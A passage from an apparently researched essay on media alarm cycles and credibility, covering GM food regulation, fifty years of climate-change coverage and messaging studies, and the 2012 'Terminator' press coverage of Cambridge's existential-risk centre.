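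Kenya banned imports of GM food in November 2012, largely because of this study. Its cabinet did not lift the ban until 2022, almost nine years after the retraction.

### Where the critics had a point

Ecological objections to GM crops have held up much better than claims about poisoning. In 1999, partly because of public concern, the British government and the industry agreed to delay commercial planting while scientists compared GM and conventional crops in about 200 fields. The results, published from 2003, showed that fields of weedkiller-tolerant beet and oilseed rape had fewer wild plants and butterflies than conventional fields, while maize fields showed the opposite. These differences came from how farmers used the weedkillers and had no bearing on whether the crops were safe to eat.

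The American experience was similar. A letter in *Nature* in May 1999 reported that pollen from insect-resistant maize killed monarch butterfly caterpillars in the laboratory, but later field studies found little danger from the most widely planted varieties. Weedkiller-tolerant crops may have done more damage, because the weedkiller farmers sprayed on them also killed the milkweed that the caterpillars eat. Scientists disagree about how much this reduced monarch numbers, but the National Academies called the spread of weeds resistant to the most common weedkiller a major agricultural problem.

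Critics also objected to the power that GM crops gave a few companies. In the mid-1990s Monsanto bought smaller firms and acquired many important patents. In 2013 the US Supreme Court confirmed that Monsanto could stop farmers from replanting its patented soya beans. This objection was about ownership, so it could not be settled by feeding studies. Since US regulators could consider only health and the environment, campaigners may have had an incentive to present other objections as worries about safety.

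Companies opposed labels partly because they thought labels would frighten customers. The economists Jane Kolodinsky and Jayson Lusk tested this after Vermont briefly required labels in 2016. Opposition to GM food there fell by about 19 percent compared with the rest of the country. The case of the British tomato purée also suggests that people minded GM food less when they could choose it.

### Who lost credibility

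Biotechnology companies lost the most. In October 1999 Monsanto's chief executive, Robert Shapiro, told a Greenpeace conference that the company had probably antagonised more people than it had persuaded. Two months later Monsanto agreed to merge with a drug company. Its shares were then well below their peak of nearly $60. American regulators still accepted the industry's case, so it lost trust mainly among European consumers, retailers and politicians.

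European food regulators had already lost much of their credibility over BSE. Britain set up an independent Food Standards Agency in 2000, and the EU founded the European Food Safety Authority in 2002. The EU agency has usually judged GM crops to be as safe as conventional ones, but national governments have repeatedly failed to agree on whether to approve them, leaving the decision to the Commission.

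Scientists as a group seem to have suffered no lasting harm. The polling company Ipsos found that 63 percent of British people trusted scientists to tell the truth in 1997, and more than 80 percent did twenty years later. Pusztai lost his post, although his supporters still regard him as a whistleblower.

Campaigners lost standing among scientists. Mark Lynas, a British writer who had helped destroy GM trial crops, apologised publicly in 2013, and in 2016 more than 100 Nobel laureates accused Greenpeace of misrepresenting the risks. But campaigners kept their political allies, and it is hard to find evidence that exaggerating the health risks made officials less willing to listen to them on other subjects, which leaves a gap in the cry-wolf argument. A group can be wrong about the most alarming part of its case and keep its influence if its supporters also care about the other parts.

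### The EU's new law on gene editing

Newer methods such as CRISPR can change a few letters of a plant's DNA without adding a gene from another species. The EU's highest court ruled in July 2018 that the existing GM laws covered plants made with such methods. The European Commission proposed separate rules in July 2023, and the European Parliament and national governments adopted them on 17 June 2026. The regulation entered into force on 16 July 2026 but will not apply until 17 July 2028, so the older GM rules still cover these plants.

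The new law creates two categories of plants made with new genomic techniques (NGTs). NGT-1 plants have a limited number of changes that conventional breeding could also have produced. Once officials have checked this, the law treats them like ordinary plants. NGT-2 plants have more complex changes and still need a risk assessment and authorisation. According to a parliamentary announcement reprinted in Europe Sun's *EP adopts new genomic techniques for plants to boost innovation*, Parliament insisted that plants engineered to tolerate weedkillers or produce insecticides could not be NGT-1.

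The law meets several of the critics' other demands. It bars organic farmers from using the new techniques and lets governments ban the cultivation of NGT-2 plants, according to *European Parliament Approves New Rules for Genomic Techniques in Agriculture* (2026) by ISAAA, an organisation that promotes GM crops. *New EU genomic plant law provides for stricter labels* (The Brussels Times, 2026) reports that companies cannot patent traits that occur in nature and that farmers keep the right to save and replant seed. *Update on Gene Editing in Agriculture in the EU* (Regnault-Roger, Thibier and Pezzotti, 2026) notes that gene-edited farm animals and microorganisms still have no simpler route to approval. Crops with genes from unrelated species, the kind that caused the alarm in the 1990s, also remain under the strict rules.

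The EU took 25 years to loosen part of Directive 2001/18, while the NIH substantially relaxed its recombinant DNA guidelines in under three. The evidence was reassuring in both cases, but the NIH could revise its own guidelines on expert advice, whereas the EU needed its Parliament and a large majority of governments to agree. The European rules had also acquired defenders, because some businesses depend on a distinction that the law created. ARGE Gentechnik-frei, which represents Austrian businesses that sell food as GM-free, complains in *Slowakei klagt gegen EU-NGT-Verordnung* (2026) that NGT-1 products will escape labelling and tracing. How long a rule lasts and how strict it is can thus depend more on who would have to agree to change it than on whether the original warning was right.

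Slovakia's government decided on 2 September 2026 to challenge the new regulation in court. Its prime minister, Robert Fico, cited health fears and called the law a matter of business, according to Týden.cz's *Fico* (2026). *Slovakia and German plant breeders sue the EU over new GMO rules*, from the campaign site GMWatch, reports that a group led by the German organic plant breeder Dottenfelder Bio-Saat has also sued, and that the EU courts had registered both cases by 23 September. If either case gets the whole regulation annulled, the older GM rules will continue to cover gene-edited plants.

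## Climate change: repeated peaks of coverage since the 1970s

Climate change has gone in and out of the news for about fifty years. Coverage has peaked three times since 1988, and an earlier burst of stories in the 1970s warned of global cooling. These repeated peaks make it easier to see how one wave of attention affects the next than in the ozone or nuclear winter cases. The main warning, about warming, was also correct, so a mistake about the danger can't explain any credibility that climate scientists lost.

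### The cooling stories of the 1970s

Average temperatures had fallen slightly since the 1940s, mostly in the northern hemisphere, and the winters of 1972 and 1973 were severe in Asia and parts of North America. People were also worried about the world's food supply. In 1974 *Time* wrote of "climatological Cassandras" who feared another ice age, and in 1975 *Newsweek* published an article called "The Cooling World".

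The 1970s articles about global cooling were more cautious than their headlines. Peterson, Connolley and Fleck (2008), in *The Myth of the 1970s Global Cooling Scientific Consensus*, found that *Newsweek* quoted four scientists by name, none of whom predicted future temperatures. But the article reported an almost unanimous view that the cooling would reduce harvests for the rest of the century, and it discussed spreading soot on the Arctic ice to melt it. *Science Digest* told readers to brace themselves for another ice age but explained that nobody then alive would see it. In 1975 *The New York Times* ran one headline saying that major cooling might be ahead and another reporting a warming trend.

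Peterson and his co-authors also searched the scientific literature from 1965 to 1979 for papers about climate change over the coming decades or century. They found 44 that pointed to warming, 20 that were neutral and 7 that pointed to cooling. By 1983 other scientists had cited the warming papers 2,043 times and the cooling papers 325 times. All three authors accept mainstream climate science and sorted the papers themselves, but even if every neutral paper had pointed to cooling, the warming papers would still have been the majority.

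The balance was less obvious to journalists at the time. By the end of 1973, the count was only ten warming papers to four cooling ones. In one of the four, published in 1971, Ichtiaque Rasool and Stephen Schneider calculated that a fourfold increase in airborne particles could trigger an ice age. Critics soon found flaws in the paper. By 1974, Schneider, who later helped produce the milder estimates of nuclear winter, was publishing papers that pointed to warming.

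Opponents of climate policy revived the cooling stories about thirty years later. In a 2003 newspaper article, former US energy secretary James Schlesinger quoted a statement from a 1972 National Science Board report that the present warm period should be ending and leading into the next ice age. Peterson and colleagues print the full passage, which put that ice age some 20,000 years away and added that human activity had possibly, or even probably, already changed the climate's course. Senator James Inhofe repeated the shortened quotation in the Senate the same year. The columnist George Will and the novelist Michael Crichton also wrote that scientists had once agreed on cooling. The British sociologist Anthony Giddens, who was not an opponent of climate policy, had made the same claim in 1999.

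The global cooling story has persisted despite corrections. *Newsweek* admitted in 2006 that its article had been badly wrong, and Peter Gwynne, who wrote it, said in 2014 that the article did not discredit today's climate scientists. In *The 1970s Global Cooling Zombie Myth*, published ten years after Peterson's count, Kirtley (2018) described the tricks people use to keep the claim in circulation.

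Climate scientists thus took the blame for a false alarm that most of them had never raised. Nobody seems to have measured how many people this persuaded, and the politicians who cited the false alarm already opposed limits on emissions. The damage to the scientists' credibility was probably small, but it lasted for decades. Careful wording inside the articles did little to prevent it because people remembered the headlines.

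### 1988 to 1992: Hansen's testimony and the climate convention

On 23 June 1988, during a severe drought, the NASA scientist James Hansen told a US Senate committee he was 99 percent certain that the recent warming was not a natural variation. His testimony made the front pages. In *Telling Stories About Global Climate Change* (1999), the communication researchers Katherine McComas and James Shanahan studied coverage in *The New York Times* and *The Washington Post* from 1980 to 1995 and found a clear rise and fall. Articles emphasised danger while coverage was rising. After it levelled off, they gave more prominence to disputes between scientists and then to the cost of acting. This pattern closely resembles Downs's stages.

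In November 1988 two United Nations agencies set up the Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change (IPCC), which assesses the research for governments. Diplomats had been preparing it before Hansen spoke, so his testimony did not cause it. Congress established a permanent federal research programme in 1990. In June 1992 governments signed the UN climate convention in Rio de Janeiro. It set no binding limits on emissions but committed its members to regular conferences.

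The attention also produced organised opposition. In 1989 oil, coal and car companies formed the Global Climate Coalition to argue against limits on emissions. The George C. Marshall Institute, which had defended Reagan's missile shield against Sagan's criticism, published its first report on global warming the same year.

Hansen had given the senators three scenarios for future emissions and called the middle one the most plausible. In 1998 Patrick Michaels, a climatologist who opposed emission limits, told Congress that Hansen's forecast had failed, but he showed only the highest scenario. Because Hansen had published all three with numbers and dates, other scientists could show what Michaels had left out. Zeke Hausfather and colleagues later checked 17 model projections published between 1970 and 2007. Ten matched the observed warming, and 14 did once the researchers allowed for differences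 between expected and actual emissions. Few groups that warn of a distant danger have a similar record of tested forecasts.

### 2006 to 2009: Gore's film, Copenhagen and the leaked emails

The best figures on later coverage come from the Media and Climate Change Observatory (MeCCO) at the University of Colorado, which counts reports that mention climate change or global warming. It now tracks 131 newspapers, radio stations and television channels in 59 countries, and its worldwide series starts in 2004. MeCCO's *A Review of Media Coverage of Climate Change and Global Warming* ranks 2007 fifth for coverage, 2009 sixth and 2008 ninth among the 22 years to 2025.

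Al Gore's film *An Inconvenient Truth* came out in 2006. In 2007 the IPCC published a major assessment and shared the Nobel Peace Prize with Gore. Coverage rose again before the Copenhagen summit in December 2009, where many people expected governments to agree on a successor to the 1997 Kyoto Protocol, the first treaty with binding limits on emissions.

About three weeks before the summit, someone posted online more than 1,000 emails taken from the Climatic Research Unit at the University of East Anglia in England. Critics called the affair "Climategate". The most quoted email, from 1999, mentioned a "trick" to "hide the decline". That email was about a graph of past temperatures based partly on tree-ring data, which stopped matching thermometer readings after about 1960. Other emails showed scientists resisting requests for their data and discussing how to keep papers they thought poor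 out of an IPCC report.

Several inquiries followed in Britain and the United States. The fullest, led by the former civil servant Muir Russell, reported in July 2010 that the scientists' honesty was not in doubt but that they had consistently failed to be open enough. It also called one version of the tree-ring graph misleading. In January 2010 the IPCC admitted a separate mistake, a claim that Himalayan glaciers could disappear by 2035. The claim was a false alarm, although it appeared on one page of a very long report and few people had noticed it before then.

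### Did the emails reduce trust?

The main American study is *Climategate, Public Opinion, and the Loss of Trust* (2013), by Anthony Leiserowitz and colleagues. They compared national surveys from autumn 2008 (about 2,200 respondents) and around New Year 2010 (about 1,000). The share of Americans who thought global warming was happening fell from 71 to 57 percent, and the share who trusted scientists as a source of information about it fell from 83 to 74 percent.

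About 29 percent of these people had heard of the emails, and only about an eighth of all respondents said the story had reduced their trust in climate scientists. Trust fell mainly among conservatives and people with strongly individualistic values, many of whom probably had doubts already. Leiserowitz and colleagues concluded that the emails had a significant effect, but also considered the recession, the weather, falling coverage and the change of government as possible causes. The surveys were more than a year apart, so they cannot separate these causes.

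Jon Krosnick, a political psychologist at Stanford University, found an even smaller loss of trust. In June 2010 he surveyed 1,000 Americans, and 71 percent said they trusted environmental scientists at least a moderate amount, about the same as in the two previous years. Only 9 percent both knew about the emails and thought they showed that climate scientists should not be trusted. The two studies asked different questions, and because Krosnick's came later, some trust may already have returned.

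In Britain, polls for the BBC found that the share of people who believed the climate was changing fell from 83 percent in November 2009 to 75 percent in February 2010. The share who thought human activity was the main cause fell from 41 to 26 percent. That winter was unusually cold, and most people who had heard about the scandals said they had not changed their minds.

The effect seems to have been brief. The biologists William Anderegg and Gregory Goldsmith (2014) found that worldwide internet searches for sceptical terms rose sharply around the time of the emails and the glacier mistake, but they found no effect lasting more than a few months. The share of Americans who believed in global warming had returned to about 70 percent by September 2012.

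Anthony Watts, who runs the sceptical blog Watts Up With That?, disagrees. In a comment that MeCCO reprints, he attributes the 2009 peak in coverage to the emails and the later fall to a loss of faith in climate scientists. The Copenhagen summit explains the timing at least as well, because thousands of journalists went there and coverage would have fallen once they went home, whatever people thought of the scientists.

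The emails did not stop American regulators either. On 7 December 2009, less than three weeks after the leak, the Environmental Protection Agency found that greenhouse gases endanger public health, which gave it the legal basis to regulate them. Opponents filed ten petitions that cited the emails. The agency reviewed and rejected them all in July 2010, and a federal court upheld its decision in 2012.

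The emails' effect on legislators is harder to judge. The House of Representatives had passed a bill to cap emissions in June 2009, but the Senate never voted on it, and Senate leaders abandoned the effort in July 2010. The Copenhagen summit produced only a short, non-binding accord. Opponents used the emails in both debates. But senators from coal and manufacturing states had objected to the cost before the leak, unemployment was close to 10 percent, and the main dispute at Copenhagen was over what the United States and China would each accept. The emails probably gave some legislators a convenient reason for a position they would have taken anyway.

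### 2018 to 2021, and the decline since

The third peak began with an IPCC report in October 2018 on the effects of 1.5°C of warming. The report said the world would have to cut carbon dioxide emissions by about 45 percent between 2010 and 2030 to stay below that level with little or no overshoot. Newspapers and campaigners turned this into "12 years" to prevent a catastrophe, though the report had not described 2030 as a sudden threshold. Greta Thunberg's school strikes spread around the world over the next year. In MeCCO's ranking of years by coverage, 2019 is fourth, 2020 is eighth because of the pandemic, and 2021 is the highest on record.

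Coverage then fell, and in 2025 it was 14 percent lower than in 2024 and 38 percent lower than in 2021. American television cut back further. Media Matters' *How broadcast TV networks covered climate change in 2025* counted 8 hours and 25 minutes of climate coverage on the three main broadcast networks, compared with 23 hours in 2022. The UN climate conference in Brazil in November 2025 produced no rise in coverage in the five leading American newspapers.

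The decline continued into 2026 but slowed during a summer of extreme heat and drought in Europe. MeCCO's *We live in troubled times* (2026) reports that coverage from January to May was 35 percent lower than a year earlier. By the end of August, the gap for the year so far had narrowed to 25 percent, and August coverage was only 2 percent lower than in August 2025, according to MeCCO's *Windfall war profits* (2026). After floods killed hundreds of people in Nepal and Tibet that month, Covering Climate Now's *Is Nepal a Turning Point in Climate Coverage?* (2026) suggested that press coverage might be starting to improve. Covering Climate Now campaigns for more climate journalism, and one month is limited evidence of a trend.

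Hot weather can bring climate change back into the news for a while. According to Observatoire des Médias sur l'Écologie's *Bilan du premier semestre 2026* (2026), environmental subjects' share of airtime on French news programmes rose from 2.8 percent in March 2026, the lowest since measurements began in 2023, to 19 percent in the week of 22 June, the highest. Much of the interest was in immediate remedies such as fans and air conditioning.

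Max Boykoff, who leads MeCCO, said in CU Boulder Today's *Climate change media coverage fell 14% in 2025* (2026) that newsrooms have fewer staff, the Trump administration produces a great deal of competing news, and editors may sense that readers are tired of the subject. Finnish journalists gave much the same reasons for writing less about COVID-19. Boykoff also thinks that political hostility makes some journalists reluctant to connect disasters with climate change, which is closer to a loss of credibility. Grist, an environmental magazine, dates the shift in attention to the start of the pandemic. Public opinion has changed much less than coverage. Reuters Institute's *Climate change and news audiences report 2025* (2025), based on surveys in eight countries, describes views and engagement as stagnant.

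### Which laws came at the peaks

| Period of heavy coverage | Laws, treaties and institutions created during it | Created in the years that followed |
|---|---|---|
| 1988–1992 | IPCC (1988), US research programme (1990), UN climate convention (1992) | Kyoto Protocol (1997), EU carbon market (2003) |
| 2006–2009 | California's limit on emissions (2006), UK Climate Change Act (2008), EU targets for 2020 (2008) | Paris Agreement (2015) |
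| 2018–2021 | UK net-zero target (2019), European Climate Law (2021) | US Inflation Reduction Act (2022) |

National and European laws fit the peaks in coverage fairly well, but the two most important treaties do not. Kyoto came five years after the first peak, and 2015, when almost every country adopted the Paris Agreement, is not among the ten years with the most coverage. Both treaties came out of the conferences that the 1992 convention had established, which meet whether or not the public is interested. The first wave of coverage therefore helped later policy mainly by leaving this process in place.

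Coverage and policy also influence each other. Climate conferences are news events, so a treaty can cause a peak in coverage rather than result from one. A law can also pass after coverage peaks. The German broadcaster DW notes that American coverage peaked in 2021, while Congress was debating Biden's climate plans, and fell steeply the next year. The Inflation Reduction Act, which offered hundreds of billions of dollars in support for clean energy, passed in August 2022, by one vote in the Senate.

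The United States has reversed some of its climate policies. In July 2025 Congress ended many of the Inflation Reduction Act's tax credits early. In January 2026 President Trump ordered the country to leave the 1992 UN climate convention, and in February the Environmental Protection Agency repealed its 2009 finding that greenhouse gases endanger health. News coverage of climate change was low at the time, but the more obvious cause was the election of a party that had opposed these policies for years. The case fits Downs's claim that institutions outlast public attention if the claim is limited to institutions that no major party wants to abolish.

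### Forecasts of disaster that expired

Climate campaigners have often attached dates to their warnings. For *Apocalypse now?* (2021), Rode and Fischbeck, two researchers at Carnegie Mellon University, collected 79 predictions of climate catastrophe made since 1970. On average, the predicted disaster was about 20 years away. By the end of 2020, the dates of 48 predictions had passed without the catastrophe. About 43 percent of all the predictions mentioned no uncertainty about the date.

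Scientists mentioned uncertainty far more often than non-scientists. But predictions that mentioned it attracted less attention online, so the public mostly saw the confident ones, which tended to come from people with less expertise. Rode and Fischbeck advise scientists to make smaller, shorter-term predictions first and build a record that people can check. This is close to Katja Grace's proposal to score predictions about AI.

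The count is limited because a list of expired predictions that civilisation will end can only contain failures. Some well-known warnings were also deadlines for action, not forecasts of when disaster would happen. In 2009 Prince Charles said the world had 96 months to save itself. When the time ran out in 2017, nobody could show that he was wrong, since he might have meant that the damage was now unavoidable. To most people it would still have looked like a false alarm. Rode and Fischbeck measured online attention and did not test whether expired predictions made people less willing to believe the next one.

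In 2013 the historian Keynyn Brysse and her colleagues argued that climate scientists err "on the side of least drama" because they fear looking alarmist. A 2019 post on RealClimate, a blog written by climate scientists, questioned this and pointed out that plenty of scientists are willing to make dramatic predictions. In 2012, for instance, the Cambridge physicist Peter Wadhams said that the Arctic Ocean could lose its summer ice by 2015 or 2016, but several million square kilometres remained in both years.

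Opponents of climate policy use failed predictions to their advantage. *Climate Media's Problem?* (2026), a guest article on Watts's blog, Watts Up With That?, explains the decline of climate coverage with the phrase "Exaggeration backfires". The blog opposed climate policy long before most of the predicted dates passed, so the article is better evidence that failed predictions help existing opponents than that they create new ones.

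### Do dire messages put people off?

A dire message might also do harm immediately, before anyone can know whether it was right. The best-known evidence is *Apocalypse Soon?*, a 2011 paper by the psychologists Matthew Feinberg and Robb Willer. They suggested that many people need to believe the world is fair. Because a disaster that will hurt innocent children threatens this belief, people may deny the disaster to protect it.

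In the first experiment described in the Association for Psychological Science's *Global warming warnings can backfire*, about a hundred students at the University of California, Berkeley, read a news article about global warming. The article ended with apocalyptic consequences in half the copies and with possible solutions in the rest. Students who read the dire ending became more sceptical, especially if they believed strongly in a just world.

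The second experiment had 45 online volunteers. Half unscrambled sentences saying that justice always prevails, and the other half unscrambled sentences saying that it often doesn't. Everyone then watched a frightening video about global warming. Those primed to believe in a just world reported 29 percent more scepticism and were 21 percent less willing to reduce their carbon footprint, according to Scientific American's *Why dire climate warnings boost skepticism*. With only 22 or 23 people in each group, these figures are very imprecise. Because everyone saw the same video, the experiment could test the explanation but not whether a dire message works worse than a hopeful one.

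A much larger experiment gave a mixed answer. Vlasceanu, Doell and colleagues (2024), in *Addressing climate change with behavioral science*, tested 11 messages and exercises on 59,440 people in 63 countries. They measured four things: belief in climate change, support for climate policies, willingness to share information, and effort on a tedious task that paid for real trees to be planted. The abstract of *Addressing climate change with behavioral science* gives the largest effects:

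| Outcome | Most effective approach | Increase |
|---|---|---|
| Belief | Making climate change feel closer | 2.3% |
| Policy support | Writing a letter to someone in a future generation | 2.6% |
| Sharing information | Gloomy message | 12.1% |
| Planting trees | None | None |

Several of the 11 approaches reduced tree planting. The benefits were largely limited to people who already accepted climate change, and the gloomy message lowered sceptics' support for climate policies.

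Feinberg and Willer's result therefore looks too strong as a general rule. The effects across 63 countries were so small that dire messages are unlikely to turn many people into sceptics. The two studies' results are closer for people who were already doubtful, though Feinberg and Willer looked at belief in a just world rather than earlier doubts. Sharing a post takes almost no effort, which may be why the gloomy message affected sharing so much more than anything else. If so, alarming coverage can spread very widely without producing much support for action.

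Other studies of fear have had mixed results. *Interindividual differences in environmentally relevant positive trait affect impacts sustainable behavior* reviews earlier work in which frightening climate messages sometimes made people more willing to act, sometimes had no effect, and sometimes made them feel that acting was useless. In *Experimental evidence on the role of framing, difficulty and domain-similarity*, doom-and-gloom arguments did not persuade more people to do a short task for an environmental cause than neutral information did, and they slightly reduced participation when the researchers pooled all their data.

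In *Psychological inoculation against climate doom*, O'Boyle, Shores and van der Linden (2026) showed 521 British adults a simulated social media feed and asked them to rate how manipulative each climate headline was, a judgment related to credibility. On a scale from 1 to 7, participants given no special instruction rated ordinary headlines 3.31 on average and doom headlines 4.40. Each additional point of perceived manipulativeness for the doom headlines was associated with a 0.13-point lower intention to act, on a five-point scale.

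O'Boyle and colleagues think that doom messages may therefore discourage action. The data also fit another explanation, that people who distrust climate news in general may both find it manipulative and intend to do less. Everyone saw both kinds of headline, so the study did not compare people who had seen doom headlines with people who hadn't. Right-leaning participants rated even the ordinary headlines 4.00 for manipulativeness, about the same as left-leaning participants rated the doom ones. But left-leaning participants rated doom headlines well above ordinary ones, at 3.99 compared with 2.71, so even the people most inclined to accept a warning can feel manipulated by it.

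## 2012: the "Terminator" headlines about a Cambridge research centre

In 2012 three people proposed a centre at the University of Cambridge to study existential risks, partly to make the subject respectable, because they thought scientists avoided it for fear of looking foolish. The proposal led to the first wave of press coverage of AI risk, and newspapers around the world illustrated their stories with pictures of the Terminator.

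### A quiet start

In the summer of 2011 the philosopher Huw Price, who was about to take up a professorship at Cambridge, shared a taxi in Copenhagen with Jaan Tallinn, one of the programmers who created Skype. Tallinn said he thought he was as likely to die in an AI accident as from heart disease or cancer. In *Cambridge, Cabs and Copenhagen*, Price (2013) writes that he had never met anyone who found the danger so pressing, let alone someone from the software industry. Price was less pessimistic, but saw no good reason to be confident that people would fare reasonably well when smarter machines arrived. He introduced Tallinn to Martin Rees, an astronomer, member of the House of Lords and former president of the Royal Society, who worried more about biotechnology.

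The subject already had a poor reputation. *Calling Attention to Elephants* (Price, 2024) says that when Price arranged for Tallinn to give a public lecture at Cambridge in February 2012, some of the hosts feared the topic was too "way out". That spring Price told Rees that people regarded some of the risks they wanted to study as "a bit flakey". Rees agreed, and said this was why the project mattered. *Risk and Scientific Reputation* (Price, 2022) says the founders decided that the centre should act as a "reputational counterweight", using Cambridge's name to make neglected risks a more respectable subject.

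Few people noticed the Centre for the Study of Existential Risk (CSER) at first. In April a two-sentence post, *New x-risk organization at Cambridge University*, announced the planned centre on LessWrong, an online forum about rationality and AI. In August Price and Tallinn asked in CSER's *AI — Can we keep it in the box?* (2012) whether people should treat AI like a suspicious package. Newspapers picked up the story in November, and a LessWrong user who posted about it then had first heard of the centre an hour earlier.

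### The announcement and the headlines

The University of Cambridge announced the plan on Sunday 25 November 2012. The next day the BBC published *Risk of robot uprising wiping out human race to be studied*, illustrated with a picture of the Terminator and a caption explaining that in the film the machines turn on the humans.

| | University of Cambridge | BBC |
|---|---|---|
| The plan | Three people had come together "to propose a new centre" | Researchers "are to assess whether technology could end up destroying human civilisation" |
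| How machines could harm people | As people harm gorillas, without hostility, by controlling the environment | Skynet, the computer in the *Terminator* films, "gained self-awareness and fought back" |
| How certain the danger is | Nobody can yet "predict this with certainty" | Dismissing concerns about a "potential robot uprising" would be dangerous |

*Cambridge to study technology's risk to humans*, an Associated Press story (Hui, 2012), quotes Price as saying that nobody knew how serious the risks were or when they might arrive, and that dismissing them was therefore "dangerous". The BBC attached this point about uncertainty to a robot uprising that neither Price nor the university had mentioned.

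The BBC quoted the founders' statement that the seriousness of the risks was difficult to assess, and Price's phrase about machines "whose interests don't include us". But it left out the explanation of how a machine could be dangerous without being hostile, and the headline and picture suggested a machine that hates people.

The university was partly to blame for the headlines. Its announcement mentioned the film *2001: A Space Odyssey*, "extinction-level" risks and a possible "Pandora's box" moment, and ended with a joke about whether anyone would be around to celebrate Cambridge's thousandth anniversary.

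Other outlets went further than the BBC. The LessWrong post *Centre for the Study of Existential Risk (CSER) at Cambridge makes headlines* (betterthanwell, 2012) listed 16 stories from two days. Another user counted eight with a picture from the *Terminator* films and eleven that mentioned them in the text. Only *New Scientist* avoided Terminator pictures, Arnold Schwarzenegger and HAL, the murderous computer in *2001*. The list was hand-picked, but headlines elsewhere were similar, such as *The Mancunion*'s "Cambridge to begin 'Terminator Studies'". *The Guardian* put a Terminator headline on a short article by Rees that contained no science fiction. *The Sunday Times* suggested that Eliezer Yudkowsky, an American researcher who has long argued that human values are very hard to program, thought it would be easy to program a machine not to kill babies.

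Google News found 119 sources for the story. Seán Ó hÉigeartaigh, who then worked at Oxford's Future of Humanity Institute and later joined the Cambridge centre, wrote under the post that the founders had deliberately made a "media splash" over the past week and had now finished. The main coverage therefore lasted about a week, with a few later pieces such as Price's essay in *The New York Times* in January 2013, whereas the waves of 2014–15 and 2023 lasted for months. Nothing in 2012 was comparable to the summer of 2023, when, as Price notes, the White House and Downing Street were discussing whether AI threatened human existence.

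### What the label "killer robots" did

Six days before the Cambridge announcement, Human Rights Watch had published a report, subtitled "The Case against Killer Robots", calling for a ban on weapons that choose and attack targets without human control. In April 2013 a coalition of groups launched the Campaign to Stop Killer Robots. These weapons are a different danger from extinction, but newspapers illustrated both with the same films, and someone measured how the "killer robots" label affected public opinion.

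Charli Carpenter, a political scientist at the University of Massachusetts, surveyed 1,000 Americans in 2013 and reported the results on the world politics blog Duck of Minerva. She asked how people felt about letting machines choose targets, using dry military language for half of them and the phrase "lethal robots" for the rest. She then asked about a campaign to ban either "fully autonomous weapons" or "killer robots". Most people opposed the weapons, nearly 40 percent of them strongly, and most supported the campaign. The wording made almost no difference to either answer, although with 500 people in each group, the survey could have missed a difference of up to about six percentage points.

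Carpenter and her colleague Kevin Young later analysed the survey in more detail for Good Authority, a political science site. Half the respondents had answered questions about science fiction films before giving their opinion of the weapons, which made no significant difference overall. People who had seen a great many such films were more opposed to the weapons, especially if they had answered the film questions first. But this group was small, and people who choose to watch those films may also differ from others in other ways.

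Opinion can still change with context. In Duck of Minerva's *Building Social Science Knowledge on Public Attitudes and Autonomous Weapons* (2016), the political scientist Michael Horowitz reported that support for autonomous weapons rose when he presented them as more necessary. Any test of wording is also limited because nearly everyone had known about the Terminator for decades. Paul Scharre, who had worked on the Pentagon's policy for these weapons, wondered whether people would fear them at all if James Cameron had never made the films (quoted by the Estonian defence think tank ICDS, 2018). Carpenter's survey cannot answer Scharre's question, because it could not measure opinion in a world without the films.

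The survey also measured opposition to the weapons, and someone can oppose killer robots while finding the campaigners against them a little ridiculous. A reader made this objection under Carpenter's post, arguing that the label would let opponents belittle the issue.

Carpenter's other work supports that reader to some extent. *The SkyNet factor* (Good Authority, 2014) describes how journalists were already using *Terminator* references in 2007. When worried scientists later asked humanitarian groups for help, the groups refused because of the hype, fearing that people would dismiss the subject as science fiction. They launched a campaign only in 2013, after deciding that the comparison was unavoidable and that it was better to use the name themselves and move quickly to the facts. In reports and meetings with governments, they used legal terms such as "meaningful human control".

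At the first United Nations meeting of experts on autonomous weapons, in May 2014, supporters of the weapons brought up science fiction to dismiss the campaigners' case as hype. One speaker opened his slides with a picture from *Terminator 2*. The tactic did not keep the subject off the agenda. Delegates from 87 countries spoke at the meeting, only 13 months after the campaign began, and that August the UN's head of disarmament said that governments should outlaw the weapons. But governments had not agreed on a ban by 2025.

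Carpenter's *Rethinking the Political / -Science- / Fiction Nexus* (2016) draws on interviews with leading campaigners and her observation of their events. The campaigners had some reason to blame opponents for the science fiction. Their account of turning the scientists away is easier to believe, because it does them little credit. It is also the clearest sign that this kind of coverage can do real harm, in this case a delay of several years while respectable organisations stayed away.

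### What the centre achieved

In November 2012 the Cambridge centre had no employees and was still seeking its first funding. The Templeton World Charity Foundation funded a large project in 2015, and CSER says its first postdoctoral researchers started that September, almost three years after the headlines. In 2016 the founders' group launched a sister centre on the future of AI with £10 million over ten years. *New Leverhulme Centre on the Future of AI*, an announcement from the time, estimated that this would pay for at least ten or so new research posts. Since 2023 both centres have been part of a larger Cambridge institute.

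The main account of the centre's influence is *Existential Risk*, a case study that the University of Cambridge submitted to the UK's 2021 assessment of research. The assessment helps determine how much public money each university receives, so Cambridge had a financial reason to make the influence look large. Much of the case study's evidence consists of letters from the centre's partners.

The case study's strongest example is a group of members of parliament formed to represent future generations. A paper written under the supervision of the centre's researchers recommended creating such a group. The researchers then set one up with politicians from several parties and ran its secretariat for the first year. The group's coordinator wrote that it would not exist without the centre's research. Such groups are informal and cannot make law, but this one held five events in Parliament on managing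 technological risks and began an inquiry into long-term thinking in government.

The centre also wrote *The Malicious Use of Artificial Intelligence* (2018) with Oxford's Future of Humanity Institute. The report examined how people could use AI for hacking, physical attacks and manipulating information. According to a University of Cambridge case study, a House of Lords committee and a programme led by US security agencies both cited the report, and it encouraged OpenAI to delay publishing some results in 2019. The case study's list of evidence shows that both citations were footnotes. Still, they show that officials were willing to rely on a centre that newspapers had linked with the Terminator six years earlier. The report was about people misusing AI, a risk that officials accept more easily than machines escaping control.

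The case study leaves out the centre's role in a 2015 conference in Puerto Rico, which may have mattered most for AI. According to its own website, the centre helped organise the conference, which led to an open letter on AI research.

Publicity probably caused little of this. The founders had made their plan and recruited eminent advisers before the headlines appeared, Tallinn was already committed to the cause, and Rees did not need a newspaper story to reach politicians. The Cambridge name also helps explain the publicity. Oxford's institute and the Singularity Institute in California had worked on the same risks for years, but they seldom got this much attention, as betterthanwell remarked.

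Some of the achievements might have happened without the centre. The case study includes a 2014 Vatican workshop on climate change that the economist Partha Dasgupta helped organise. Dasgupta chaired the centre, but he had been a professor at Cambridge since 1992, and the centre had not yet hired its first postdoctoral researchers.

The coverage may have made fundraising and recruitment easier, since far more people had heard the term "existential risk". But it is hard to find a donor or researcher who came because of the coverage. Price thinks the centre's work may have helped bring AI risk into the mainstream, especially early on, but that it would be difficult to separate its influence from other causes.

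### Signs of harm

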